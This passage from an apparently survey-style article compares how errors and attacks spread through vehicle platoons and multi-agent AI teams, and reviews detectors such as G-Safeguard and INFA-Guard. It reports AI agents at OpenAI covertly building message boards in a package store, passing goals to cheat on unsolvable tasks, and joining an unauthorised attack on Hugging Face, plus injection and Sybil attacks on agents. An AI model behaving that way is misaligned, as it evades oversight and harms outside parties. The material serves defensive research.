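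How fast the error spread depended on how the team was arranged. In a chain, it spread one agent at a time. In a team with a central coordinator, it spread to the workers once the coordinator adopted it, and in a shared conversation it reached everyone within three messages. In the two teams with a coordinator, an error that started with the coordinator reached all the agents, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10% to 16% of them.

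These results probably overstate how easily an agent's own mistake would spread. The researchers put the notice into the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust. In a separate test, they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, and in almost every setting it reached the final output in under 12% of runs. When they made the claim look like a routine requirement of the job, it got through in at least 85% of runs on five of the six frameworks. The tests used different claims and measures, so their rates are not directly comparable. But together the results suggest that agent teams filter out many stray errors and are much worse at stopping errors that seem authoritative.

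Xie and colleagues also argue that an error takes more work to correct the longer it goes uncorrected. When they intervened at step 2, the team had built up 1.0 rounds of contaminated work on average, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6. But this measure counts the work done before the correction, so it would rise with time even if correcting the agents stayed just as easy. It shows how much work a team may have to redo, but not whether the agents become harder to correct.

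A bias can spread without any false statement. In *Thought Virus* (2026), Weckbecker and colleagues started with one agent that had acquired a preference for a particular animal. Its conversations looked harmless but shifted the preferences of the agents it talked to, apparently without either side detecting the change. The bias weakened with distance from the first agent but persisted. A preference for an animal does no damage in itself, but a reviewer reading these messages would find no false claim to correct or instruction to block.

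### How this compares with a platoon's gain

The bias in *Thought Virus* is the closest match to a disturbance in a string-stable platoon, because it has a size that shrinks from one member to the next. If every handoff reduced it by the same proportion, as a constant gain below 1 does, it would eventually become negligible. A bias that is still measurable at the far end of a test network might disappear in a longer one, or it might level off.

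In a stable platoon of cars, a disturbance shrinks as it passes down the line, so the tenth car barely moves out of place. By contrast, an agent told to delete files either deletes them or leaves them alone, so the tenth agent to obey does as much damage as the first. Only the number of agents that obey can grow or shrink.

In the chain experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, infected agents later in the chain passed the action instructions on in about half of their meetings. At that rate, if each agent met only one other, an instruction would have about one chance in a thousand of being passed on ten times in a row. If each infected agent met three new ones, it would infect 1.5 of them on average (the reproduction number), and the number of infected agents would grow. The same instruction on the same model can therefore die out in one network and spread through another. In a simple platoon,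 each car has only one car directly behind it, so the gain alone determines whether an error grows or shrinks as it passes from car to car.

Xie and colleagues offer a formula for teams in which agents read each other's output repeatedly. In the early rounds, while most agents are still unaffected, the error multiplies each round by roughly

growth factor = 1 − δ + β × ρ

The formula has three inputs:

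- *β* is the chance that an affected agent's output leads one of its readers to adopt the error in a given round.
- *δ* is the chance that an affected agent drops the error in a given round.
- *ρ* measures how strongly the topology feeds messages back through the group. Mathematically, it is the spectral radius of the table that records who reads whom. When every agent reads every other, *ρ* is the size of the group minus one.

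The error grows when the factor is above 1, which happens whenever *β* × *ρ* is larger than *δ*. To estimate the inputs, the researchers tracked a meaningless codeword through groups of five agents over five rounds. When every agent could read every other, *ρ* was 4 and the best fit gave a *β* of 0.37 and a *δ* of 0.025. The growth factor is then about 2.5, so one affected agent becomes two or three within a round. The agents almost never dropped the codeword, but they also had little reason to drop a string with no meaning.

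The formula wrongly suggests that an error will not spread through a one-way chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so *ρ* is zero and the growth factor can't exceed 1. But in the chain of five agents, the codeword ended up in 92% of them, because an error can pass from the first agent to the last without a loop. For such a team, the useful number is the chance that the error survives each handoff, which corresponds to gain in a platoon. Xie and colleagues describe their criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

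They also used the model to examine a defensive filter that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with a record of confirmed claims, and sends contradicted ones back to the sender. In a team with a coordinator, the filter's fastest setting cut *β* from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents affected at the end of a run from 80% to 18%.

That is a large improvement, but the fitted values still give a growth factor of about 1.12. Under the researchers' formula, an error keeps spreading when the factor is above 1, so the filter slowed the spread without reversing it. The error might still spread widely in a longer job.

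The filter also had to block the false claims it found. Without its blocking step, only 3.1% of final outputs were free of the planted error, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all. The weakened filter still used computing power to check claims, but the false ones reached the next agent anyway.

### Looking for spread on a public agent network

In all the experiments so far, researchers planted the seed themselves. To find out whether anything similar happens in public, Papadopoulos and colleagues examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of users at its peak.

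The researchers started with 1.4 million posts published up to 18 March 2026 and removed a spam campaign that accounted for half of them. They then searched for keywords that suggested self-spreading text, such as requests to repost something or to change an agent's instructions, which left about 35,000 posts. A language model picked out about 2,000 that looked like real attempts, written by about 400 accounts. The researchers then looked for other posts that shared links, phrases or content with those 2,000.

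Several groups of matching posts at first looked like successful spread, but in nearly every case one account or a handful of accounts had written most of the posts. The most prominent attempt asked agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation. Seven accounts posting in step produced most of its traffic. Some other agents followed the request, but activity soon died out after the seven stopped, and the invitation had spread at most one handoff beyond them.

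The one partial exception was Crustafarianism, an invented religion for agents, which drew more independent posts and slightly outlasted its main promoter. It was also popular with people, so human owners may have prompted some of those posts.

A laboratory test gave a similar result. The researchers ran their search on a local copy of the network and found no message that spread through posts alone. Agents were more suspicious, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and reposts lost most of the original content. Only a version that also relied on conventional malware had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash.

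The Moltbook search looked only for explicit attempts to spread, so it could not have detected a false claim that agents repeated in good faith, or a bias like the one in *Thought Virus*. It is good evidence that crude self-copying messages were not spreading from agent to agent in early 2026, but it provides little evidence about less explicit kinds of spread.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. An effective one takes a lot of work to produce and often fails on other models. Attackers also have easier options. In many coding teams, all the agents share one machine, so an attacker who controls one agent has no need to infect the rest. On a social network, an attacker can flood the site with posts.

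Those reasons weaken as companies connect more agents and give them different permissions. If only one agent can approve payments, and outsiders cannot contact it, an attacker may have to go through several others to reach it. The tests could also overstate or understate how easily an infection spreads. The agents had short sessions, little previous work and, in the chain experiment, often nothing else to do, which made them easier to infect. But they also had little time to spread anything.

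Models also change quickly. The newest models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI was already preparing a more capable model, Astra, in the month the study appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the action instructions much better than the smaller models did, but GPT-5.4 did not, so a newer model is not necessarily safer.

### The message boards inside OpenAI

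The largest documented case of spread that nobody staged happened inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's own account. The agents were running in training and in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had intended many of them to work in isolation.

In May, some of these agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages, which nobody had designed for messages. OpenAI found that this kind of communication often started with one agent saving a note for its own later use. Other agents then found the note and began using the same place to communicate.

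In early July, OpenAI staff rebuilt the store after an outage, which also erased the messages. The people leading the response did not yet know that the board existed or why it mattered. By 8 July, agents in a new round of tests had created another board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces how the new board grew. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined. By 13 July, about 1,200 had joined and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

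Assignments, as well as information, spread through the group. One agent took on the role of coordinator and handed out work, and the agents that accepted it often passed parts of it on. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident, one of which was agents adopting goals from one another. In one case it describes, an agent recognised that a planned action on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead within six minutes. OpenAI concludes that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

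No outsider had planted a message, so these agents were misaligned rather than hijacked. The group was also 200 times larger than the teams in the *Mind Viruses* and Microsoft experiments. The number of participants is a poor measure of how persuasive the messages were, because some of the growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July.

Many agents also had a reason to cheat before they found the board. Of the tasks agents discussed there, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these tasks were already looking for a way around them. The figures therefore include both agents that got the aim of cheating from others and agents that already had it and found help on the board.

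Deleting the messages can therefore stop only the aims that agents picked up by reading them. When OpenAI cleared the first board and restarted the tests, the new agents didn't have their predecessors' notes, but they had the same kinds of tasks and a shared place to write, and they soon built a second board.

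## Checking messages against independent evidence

A receiver that tests a message before acting on it can stop an error at the first handoff, whatever is wrong with the sender. Vehicle engineers call this misbehaviour detection, which means finding network members that send false or harmful data despite valid credentials. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe it in their survey as checking whether a message matches the real world, whereas ordinary intrusion detection looks for traffic that resembles an attack.

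Methods for checking messages between vehicles differ in what they assess and how many vehicles they draw on. Plausibility checks assess the data in one vehicle's messages, and consistency checks compare data from several vehicles. Behavioural checks assess how the sender transmits, such as whether it sends far more messages than the protocol allows. Trust-based methods score each sender on its record. The score depends on some other check to establish which past messages were true, and it changes slowly when a sensor breaks on a car with a good record. Plausibility and consistency checks can work on a car the receiver has never encountered.

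### Is the claim physically possible?

A plausibility check compares a message with a model of how vehicles move. The simplest kind rejects impossible values, such as a speed of 500 metres per second. A stronger kind compares two messages from the same car. Suppose a car reports a speed of 20 m/s and, one second later, a position 60 metres further on. At that speed it would have moved only about 20 metres, so at least one of the values is false. This check works only if the receiver can link both messages to the same car, which is hard because cars regularly switch certificates to avoid being tracked.

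The receiver can test a message more directly with its own sensors. If the truck ahead reports that it is braking hard, but the radar shows a steady gap of 12 metres, the receiver can reject the message without consulting other agents. However, a truck that waits for its radar to confirm every message loses the early warning that radio provides.

Plausibility checks work even when most of the other cars are lying, but they need a margin that an attacker can exploit. A cap on claimed speed, for example, must be high enough to accept honest drivers who are speeding, so an attacker can claim any false speed below the cap. The attacker in the Kalogiannis study that shifted its claimed position in small steps, with speed and acceleration to match, used this kind of margin.

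### Does the claim fit what other cars report?

If nine cars on a stretch of motorway report speeds of about 25 m/s and a tenth reports that it has stopped, a consistency check marks the tenth as suspect. Building such a check takes little knowledge of vehicle physics, but the check requires most of the nearby cars to be honest. Several attackers surrounding a car can send matching false reports that make a true message look suspect. The check can also flag an honest car that is the first to reach a traffic jam, because no car behind it can confirm its reported speed yet.

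### Learned classifiers and the VeReMi data

Engineers write the rules for the checks above, whereas a learned classifier derives its rule from many messages that researchers have labelled true or false. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024), for example, uses six fields from each message: the time and the sender's temporary identity, position, speed, acceleration and heading.

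Staging large attacks on real roads would be expensive and dangerous, so the labelled messages come from simulations. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) published the first public set, *VeReMi*, so that researchers could compare detectors on the same data. It contains 225 simulations set in a model of Luxembourg's traffic, each lasting 100 seconds and involving 35 to 519 vehicles. In each simulation, an average of 10%, 20% or 30% of the cars are attackers, which all broadcast the same kind of false position. The data consist of every message each car received and a separate record of what was true.

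The researchers tried four simple checks on these data. A range check rejects a message if the claimed position is too far away for the radio signal to have reached the receiver. A speed check compares the claimed speed with the distance between two reported positions. A movement check rejects cars that barely move. The fourth check, which flags cars that suddenly appear nearby, never outperformed the others. The table shows the results for the other three.

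| What the attacker broadcasts | Range check | Speed check | Movement check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fixed position every time | Works well | Poor | Works well |
| Its true position, shifted by a fixed amount | Poor | Fails | Fails |
| A random position anywhere on the map | Works well | Works well | Fails |
| A random position near the true one | Poor | Works well | Fails |
| True positions at first, then a frozen one | Poor | Works well | Works well in dense traffic |

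The fixed shift is the hardest to detect because the false track has the same shape and speed as the real one. Only evidence from outside the messages, such as radar, could show that the whole track is in the wrong place. The speed check also raised false alarms when cars braked for traffic lights, because their speed changed considerably in the second between two messages.

Some errors depended on where the receiver was. A car close to the fixed false position could not detect that attack with the range check, because a message from there was plausible. An average detection rate does not show these differences between cars, so van der Heijden and colleagues also measured how unevenly the errors were distributed among them.

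Results on VeReMi show which checks detect which known false messages under identical conditions. They don't show how a detector would perform against a mixture of attacks, because each simulation contains only one. They also can't show whether detection would prevent a crash, because the messages are recordings and the cars can't react to an alarm. Later versions cover more attacks, and the one used in *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* has 19 types, with 30% of vehicles misbehaving. Kalogiannis and colleagues report that on an extended version of the data, plausibility and consistency checks detected false positions with about 85% accuracy but false speeds with only about 40%.

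These data differ from a real road most in their share of attackers. Some researchers widen this gap to give their classifiers more examples. *Privacy-Preserving Intrusion Detection in Software-defined VANET using Federated Learning with BERT* (2024) resampled VeReMi into 50,000 honest messages and about 150,000 false ones. That may help with training, but it makes the data a poor test of performance in a network where almost everyone is honest.

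### Two detectors built for platoons

A platoon detector has to recognise attacks even during unusual but legitimate manoeuvres. Kalogiannis and colleagues first tested an existing detector based on a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating an object's true motion from noisy measurements. The detector had worked in steady driving, but it raised false alarms in every scenario in which a car joined the middle of the platoon or left it. As the gap for a joining car opened, the car behind the gap flagged the car ahead as malicious, and then the next car back did the same.

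The replacement detector uses hidden Markov models, which describe a process as a series of unobserved stages that each produce typical measurements. During a join, for example, the gap widens in one stage and closes in another. The detector has separate models for steady driving, joining and leaving, trained on each car's distance and speed relative to the car ahead. On the road, it finds the model that best fits the last few seconds of measurements. It raises an alarm if that model fits them much worse than it fitted its training data.

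They tested the detector in the same simulated platoons as their attacks, at 50 to 150 km/h. The best version reached an F1 score of about 87%. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacks detected. If both were 87%, about 13% of alarms would be false and the detector would miss about 13% of attacks. Raising the alarm threshold improved precision but lowered recall. The researchers also warn that a sophisticated attack can still cause a crash after it has been detected.

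Ghosh and Roy (2025), in *Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO*, measured how quickly a detector responds. They simulated twelve cars on a 600-metre ring road. Their detector uses the cars' control rule to predict each gap, then compares the prediction with the measured gap. The difference is called a residual, and Lyons and colleagues use one in their own controller. For each car, the alarm signal is

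signal = (measured gap − predicted gap)² − the same quantity for the car ahead

with negative values counted as zero. The subtraction makes it less likely that a disturbance passed down the line will set off an alarm for every car behind it. The researchers chose the alarm threshold by studying the signal when there was no attack.

Forty seconds into a simulation of city driving, an attacker began corrupting the radio data sent to the eighth car, which then started to follow a false acceleration. The detection signal crossed its threshold within 8 seconds. This check uses measured gaps between cars, not radio messages, so an attacker can't defeat it just by making the false values agree with each other.

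Eight seconds is still slow for a platoon. The cars aimed to stay 1.3 seconds apart, so a false command to brake hard could cause a collision long before the alarm. The alarm also identified the eighth car, which was the victim, and finding the sender takes further work. Because the test covered only one attack scenario, it gives a detection time but no rate of missed attacks or false alarms.

### Why most accusations can be wrong

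Even a good detector produces mostly false accusations if bad members are rare. Suppose 1 member in 1,000 is bad. The detector flags 95% of bad members and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. These figures are assumptions chosen for the example. In a network of 100,000 members:

- 100 are bad, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the detector flags 999 of them.

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged members, about 9%, are bad. The same detector would look excellent on VeReMi, because if 30% of members were bad, about 98% of its flags would be correct.

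Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not reveal this problem, because a detector that never flags a member would be 99.9% accurate in this network. Van der Heijden and colleagues therefore recommend reporting precision and recall, but precision also depends on how many bad members the test contains.

Repeating the check helps a lot if the errors are independent, meaning an honest member flagged once is no more likely than any other honest member to be flagged next time. The table shows the results of different rules for accusing a member.

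| Rule for accusing a member | Bad members accused, of 100 | Honest members accused, of 99,900 | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Two checks out of two flag it | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two checks out of three flag it | 99 | 30 | 77% |
| Three checks out of three flag it | 86 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

Requiring every check to agree removes nearly all the false accusations but lets more bad members through. Requiring two out of three finds more bad members than a single check does, and most of the accusations are still correct.

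Independent checks are hard to get. If an honest car has a badly fitted satellite receiver, its position will look wrong every time. If half of the false alarms have a lasting cause like this, about 500 honest members will fail every check, and the share of correct accusations will stay near 15% however often the network repeats it. The two cars that raised false alarms during a join did not provide independent evidence either, because both were reacting to the same manoeuvre. A second check adds most when it uses a different kind of evidence, such as radar after a check on the message's contents.

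A low false-alarm rate per message can also produce frequent false alarms. In VeReMi's densest traffic, a car received about 1,000 messages in 100 seconds on average. If all of them were honest, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm about every ten seconds.

### Which of an agent's claims can be checked

A receiver can check some of an agent's claims against evidence outside the message. It can rerun a program's tests, open a file to see whether the sender described it correctly, or look in a payment system's log to see whether a payment went out.

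The evidence used to check a message often supports only part of its claim. Passing tests don't show that a program is correct, and an agent that can edit the tests can make them pass. A payment log proves that money left the account but not that the invoice was genuine.

Other claims give the receiver nothing similar to look up. "This contract carries little risk" is a judgement, and two competent reviewers may disagree about it. "I will only read these files" is an intention, which the receiver can check against a log only after the sender has acted. Summaries fall in between. The receiver can check any sentence in a summary against the original, but it can find omissions only by reading the whole original, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

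### Detectors that use the pattern of messages

Most detectors for agent teams learn what compromised agents' messages tend to look like and how those messages move through the team, without checking whether the claims in them are true.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an influential example. After each round of discussion, the system converts every agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then builds a graph with agents as points and their messages as links. A graph neural network, a learned model designed for graphs, combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that write to it, and estimates from the result the probability that the agent is compromised. The system then cuts the outgoing links of agents flagged as likely compromised, so they can't influence the next round.

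The researchers trained it on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, knowing which agents were attackers. They used three kinds of attack: instructions to argue for wrong answers to quiz questions, misleading tool results, and false information planted in an agent's memory. They measured the share of agents that gave a malicious or wrong output, so the measure also counts ordinary mistakes.

In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, this share was 29% in the opening round. Three rounds later, it was 46% without a defence and 27.5% with G-Safeguard, so the defence stopped nearly all of the spread. After training on teams of eight, G-Safeguard also reduced the share in a team of 65 from 51% to 12%.

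The results varied by model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, tool attacks did more harm with G-Safeguard than without it in all four topologies tested. In the star-shaped team, for example, the share was 17% without G-Safeguard and 25% with it. Wang and colleagues also note that their system can act only after an attack has begun, when some agents may already be affected.

An honest agent that has accepted a false claim keeps repeating it after the attacker is gone. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats these affected agents as well as the attackers. In its tests, removing only the attackers left the share of bad outputs after three rounds 30% higher for tool attacks and 11% higher for memory attacks than treating both groups did.

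INFA-Guard therefore gives each agent two scores, one for being an attacker and one for having been infected. It calculates them from the agent's latest message, how much that message differs from the one before, and the average of all its messages so far. It also applies the rule that an agent can be infected only if a neighbour passed the error on. If a suspected agent has no suspicious neighbours, is far from any known attacker and has a score that isn't rising, the system treats the suspicion as a false alarm. Otherwise it flags the most suspicious neighbour as well. It replaces attackers with copies of the agent that seems least likely to be an attacker, and uses a language model to rewrite the infected agents' replies.

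The next table shows the share of GPT-4o-mini agents with bad outputs after three rounds in randomly connected teams, as measured by Zhou and colleagues.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Wrong answers, general knowledge | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Wrong answers, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
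| Misleading tool results | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| False memories | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

INFA-Guard also did well on a second model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, although another defense, AgentSafe, did better there against tool attacks (0.3% versus 3.7% for INFA-Guard). INFA-Guard added less than 10% to the amount of text the models processed.

Some of this improvement may come from the repair step rather than from better detection. GPT-4o rewrites the infected replies, and it is stronger than the GPT-4o-mini agents and is instructed to give the correct answer. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the repair step hurt performance the most. A team whose agents already run on the strongest available model would have no better model to correct them.

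The rule about neighbours resembles a plausibility check on a car, since an infection can't jump across the network, just as a truck can't jump fifty metres. But the rule holds only if the graph includes every route between agents. A graph of only the official channels would have shown no connection between the OpenAI agents that left each other notes in a package store.

### Newer detectors and unfamiliar attacks

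Wang and colleagues tested their detector on models, topologies and team sizes it had not been trained on, but with the same three kinds of attack. Zhou and colleagues also used these three kinds. Both sets of results therefore show that a detector can recognise familiar kinds of attack in new settings, which is easier than recognising a new kind of attack.

Several later projects address that harder problem. BlindGuard, which *SAIGuard* (2026) describes as a defence against unknown attacks, learns without labelled examples of attackers. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) makes detection harder by giving malicious inputs the same format and style as ordinary ones, so that they differ only in their purpose and false content. Its detector uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, rather than the wording of messages.

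The broadest comparison of detectors covers mistakes that agents make by themselves. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) had teams of agents solve puzzles arranged like escape rooms, in which each answer feeds into later steps. The correct result of every step is known, so a program can label each error. The study used five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and tested 25 detectors on 17,180 steps, about a fifth of which contained errors.

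Each detector's AUROC score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen faulty step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. G-Safeguard scored 0.83 when trained on fully labelled data. Two general-purpose methods, XGBoost and Random Forest, scored slightly higher, at 0.88 and 0.86, so detecting these errors did not require a model of who wrote to whom. Methods without labels scored at most 0.60, and those trained only on correct steps scored at most 0.70. BlindGuard was among the methods tested.

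This is a problem for real deployments, where nobody has labelled the errors in advance. The tested errors were also unintentional, so the scores don't directly measure how well the detectors would find an attacker. They do show how much current detectors depend on earlier examples of similar failures.

The detectors did worst on planning, with an average score of 0.51, barely better than guessing, when an agent chose which puzzle to attempt next. The first error in a chain was slightly harder to detect than an isolated error, while errors in the middle of the chain were easier. A detector may therefore flag an agent that repeated a mistake and miss the one that made it, much as Ghosh and Roy's alarm flagged the car that received false data.

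### What could do radar's job for an agent

Radar helps a car check the messages it receives because the car controls the radar, the radar measures some of the same things the messages describe, and the sender can't change the reading except by moving. G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard have no such independent source. They work from text that the suspect agents wrote, so an attacker who writes like an honest agent also manipulates the evidence used to check its claims.

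A tool log comes closer to independent evidence if the tool writes it and no agent can edit it. So does a bank's own record of a payment, or a test run on a clean machine with tests that the sender could not change. The important property in each case is who can write to the evidence. A shared folder that every agent can edit is no better than a message, however official its files look.

Activations are also partly independent of an agent's messages, because the agent doesn't compose them the way it composes text. But an operator can use them only for models it runs or has internal access to, and it needs a detector to interpret them. They might reveal that an agent is behaving unusually, whereas a test result is direct evidence of whether the agent's claim is true.

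Checking a message against its original source carries a risthat checking it against radar does not, because a document can contain instructions and a radar reading is only a number. In the bug-report team, if the agent that installs software opened the original report to check the summary it received, it would read the planted instruction itself. It is safer for an ordinary program to fetch the evidence and return something narrow, such as whether the requested package is on a list approved by the maintainers. This is more useful than checking whether the summary is faithful, because here the summary accurately reflects a malicious report.

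Review by another agent doesn't necessarily provide independent evidence. A reviewer that sees only the sender's text has no new evidence, and if it runs on the same model, it may share the sender's faults. A reviewer adds more when it can run the tests or query the records itself, but a badly written query can still produce misleading evidence. In *MAADBench*, agents made mistakes in about a third of their tool calls, so a failed check may be due to the reviewer's mistake rather than an error in the message.

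The lesson from vehicles therefore applies well to claims about files, tests and completed actions. Software has an advantage, because agents can usually wait for a test to finish, while a truck can't wait for its radar. The lesson applies poorly to judgements and plans, because no outside record contains the answer. Breaking a judgement into factual parts makes some of it checkable. For example, a receiver can't look up whether a contract carries little risk, but it can check whether the contract limits liability and when it expires.

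## One party posing as many

Some of the checks described so far depend on counting members. A consistency check may flag one car because its reports conflict with those of nine others, and an agent may accept a surprising claim because three colleagues confirm it. Counting works only if those members are separate. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many members and can supply the majority itself.

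### Why separate identities are hard to prove

Members of a network know each other only through messages and through identities such as the keys that sign those messages. A party can't forge another member's key, but it can generate a thousand new keys and present each as a separate member. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network cannot realistically prevent this without a trusted authority that vouches for identities.

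Without an authority, a member can test each new identity itself. The test has to be a task that one party could not do twice at once, such as a puzzle that takes up most of an ordinary computer's capacity. Douceur found two problems with such tests:

- An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve ten puzzles at once, and so present ten identities.
- If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can solve a puzzle for one identity and then use the same computer for the next, without limit.

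Members can also accept newcomers that other members vouch for. If a newcomer needs *q* members to vouch for it, attackers who control *q* accepted identities can vouch for as many false ones as they like.

If honest members do not coordinate their tests, even one attacker with an ordinary computer can acquire multiple identities by showing a different one to each group of *q* honest members in turn. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, the attacker gets 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest members. A network built to tolerate a third of its identities being bad could then tolerate only about one bad member in 300.

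The network could prevent all this if every member had nearly the same resources, all members tested all identities at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required exceeded the total number of bad members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. Equal resources are especially unlikely among AI agents, because anyone can rent more computing power.

That leaves a trusted authority, though a system may rely on one without its designers noticing. For example, a network that identifies members by internet address depends on whoever allocates the addresses. An authority must also ensure that each party gets only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this.

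### Why an honest car has many identities

Vehicle networks have a central authority, but it deliberately gives each car many identities. If a car signed every message with the same certificate, anyone with enough radio receivers could track it. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (Yoshizawa, Singelée and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual solution. Each car has a long-term certificate that it shows only to the authority, and a pool of short-lived pseudonym certificates for signing messages. It switches to a different pseudonym certificate every few minutes and changes its network addresses at the same time.

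In the American design, a car receives 20 certificates for each week, loaded up to three years in advance. European schemes mostly use pools of 10 to 100. Cars store certificates in advance because they can't count on a connection to the authority when they need a new one.

A dishonest car can use its whole pool of certificates at once. *Is it really easy to detect sybil attacks in C-ITS environments* (Hammi, Idir and colleagues, 2022) describes how an attacker could fake a traffic jam this way. The attacker records messages from real cars, changes the speed and acceleration in them to zero, updates the time and signs each message with a different certificate. Receivers can't tell that the certificates belong to one car, because the system is designed to hide that. With 20 certificates, the attacker can fake a queue of 20 stationary cars. Drivers who take another route to avoid it leave the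 road clear for the attacker.

Hammi and colleagues added fake vehicles to an hour of simulated motorway traffic around Cologne, increasing the number of vehicles by 10%. They used a standard statistical method to look for clusters in the message data. In the results, the fake vehicles were mixed in with the real ones, most thoroughly when they copied real cars' movements. The test used only the values inside the messages, so it doesn't rule out detection by other means, such as measuring where the radio signals came from.

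### What the remedies cost in privacy

Hammi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 approaches to the problem. The table shows the main types.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost in privacy | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid certificate at a time | Certificates become valid one after another | A car's certificates become easy to link | Needs a different way of issuing certificates |
| Ban on quick reuse | A car that returns to a recent certificate too soon leaves evidence of cheating | Little | Tested on a single simulated road |
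| Signal checks | Three roadside units measure signal strength and find that several "cars" share one transmitter | Little, unless the units also record each car's path | Every car must be in range of three units |
| Trajectory checks | Cars collect signed proofs of where they have been, and fake cars turn out to share one history | High, because each car carries a record of its journey | Honest cars on the same road also look alike |
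| Linking by an authority | An authority can find out whether suspicious certificates belong to one car | Depends on who can request a link | Does not catch an attacker that replays other cars' messages |

Some researchers have also proposed puzzles like Douceur's. Hammi and colleagues reject them for vehicles partly because an attacker can easily use a more powerful computer than an ordinary car has. They conclude that most of the approaches could not work in current systems, because they allow tracking, conflict with the standards or cannot handle enough vehicles.

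Linking by an authority reduces privacy the least, if its operators follow the rules. The American design divides the necessary information among several organisations, so that none can identify a car alone. The European standard has no equivalent authority. Even in the American system, linking starts only after other cars have reported a problem, which may be too late to prevent a crash.

The pools may also protect privacy less than their designers intended. Yoshizawa and colleagues cite a study in which up to 80% of vehicles could be tracked despite their changing certificates, using details in the status messages such as a vehicle's size. If tracking is that easy, drivers would lose less privacy from a limit on simultaneous certificates than the table suggests.

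### Fake cars inside a platoon

A few false identities in the right places are enough to disrupt a platoon of cars. In *Effects of Colluding Sybil Nodes in Message Falsification Attacks for Vehicular Platooning* (2017), Boeira, Barcellos and colleagues simulated eight cars travelling at 100 km/h. The cars used a consensus controller that received radio data from the leader and the car directly ahead. The attacker drove in another lane and inserted cars that existed only as radio messages.

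In the simplest scenario, one fake car appeared between the leader and the first follower, and another between the first and second followers. The first fake car suddenly reported a position 250 metres further back, so the first follower braked hard. The second fake car reported a position 250 metres further forward, so the second follower accelerated to about 135 km/h. The two followers collided within four seconds.

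The researchers ran the emergency-braking scenario with seven fake cars and the other scenarios with two, then ran each again with only one. The table gives the time until the first collision and the difference in speed between the two cars involved.

| Scenario | Several fake cars | One fake car |
|---|---|---|
| Large false positions | 3.9 s, 134.7 km/h | 7.9 s, 70.6 km/h |
| Position error that grows gradually | 19.2 s, 12.6 km/h | 37.4 s, 8.2 km/h |
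| False positions while the leader brakes hard | 4.2 s, 137.3 km/h | 4.2 s, 137.3 km/h |
| Fake leader in the place of an uninvolved real car | 2.6 s, 105.8 km/h | 5.8 s, 30.2 km/h |
| Fake member in the place of an uninvolved real car | 5.5 s, 49.5 km/h | 5.5 s, 49.3 km/h |

Extra identities roughly halved the time to a collision in three scenarios and made almost no difference in the other two. For emergency braking, the figures understate the effect of the extra identities because they cover only the first collision. With seven fake cars, every car behind the leader accelerated, which caused a chain of crashes.

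The last two scenarios targeted platoons that use radar to confirm that the car ahead exists. The attacker claimed the position of a real car that was not part of the platoon. The follower's radar would detect that car in the claimed position and appear to confirm the false identity. The attacker could then add more fake cars in front of the real one, where the follower's radar could not check for them.

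These results depend on several simplifications. The study did not simulate the radar, and it placed the fake cars directly in the platoon instead of having them ask to join. A sudden jump of 250 metres would also fail a basic plausibility check. The gradual error would be harder to catch, but it took much longer to cause a crash and the impact was far weaker. The consensus controller is also unusually vulnerable to false positions, as the earlier simulations showed. Several identities add the ability to push two cars in opposite directions at once, and the study is therefore better evidence of that than of how likely such crashes are.

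### Three auditors with one owner

Microsoft Research tried a Sybil attack on the agents on its internal platform. The attacker controlled three accounts with official-sounding names, and creating them required only the standard registration. The attacker used each account to message a victim about the same invented audit, in different words and at slightly different times. Each message named the other two accounts as independent auditors who could confirm the request.

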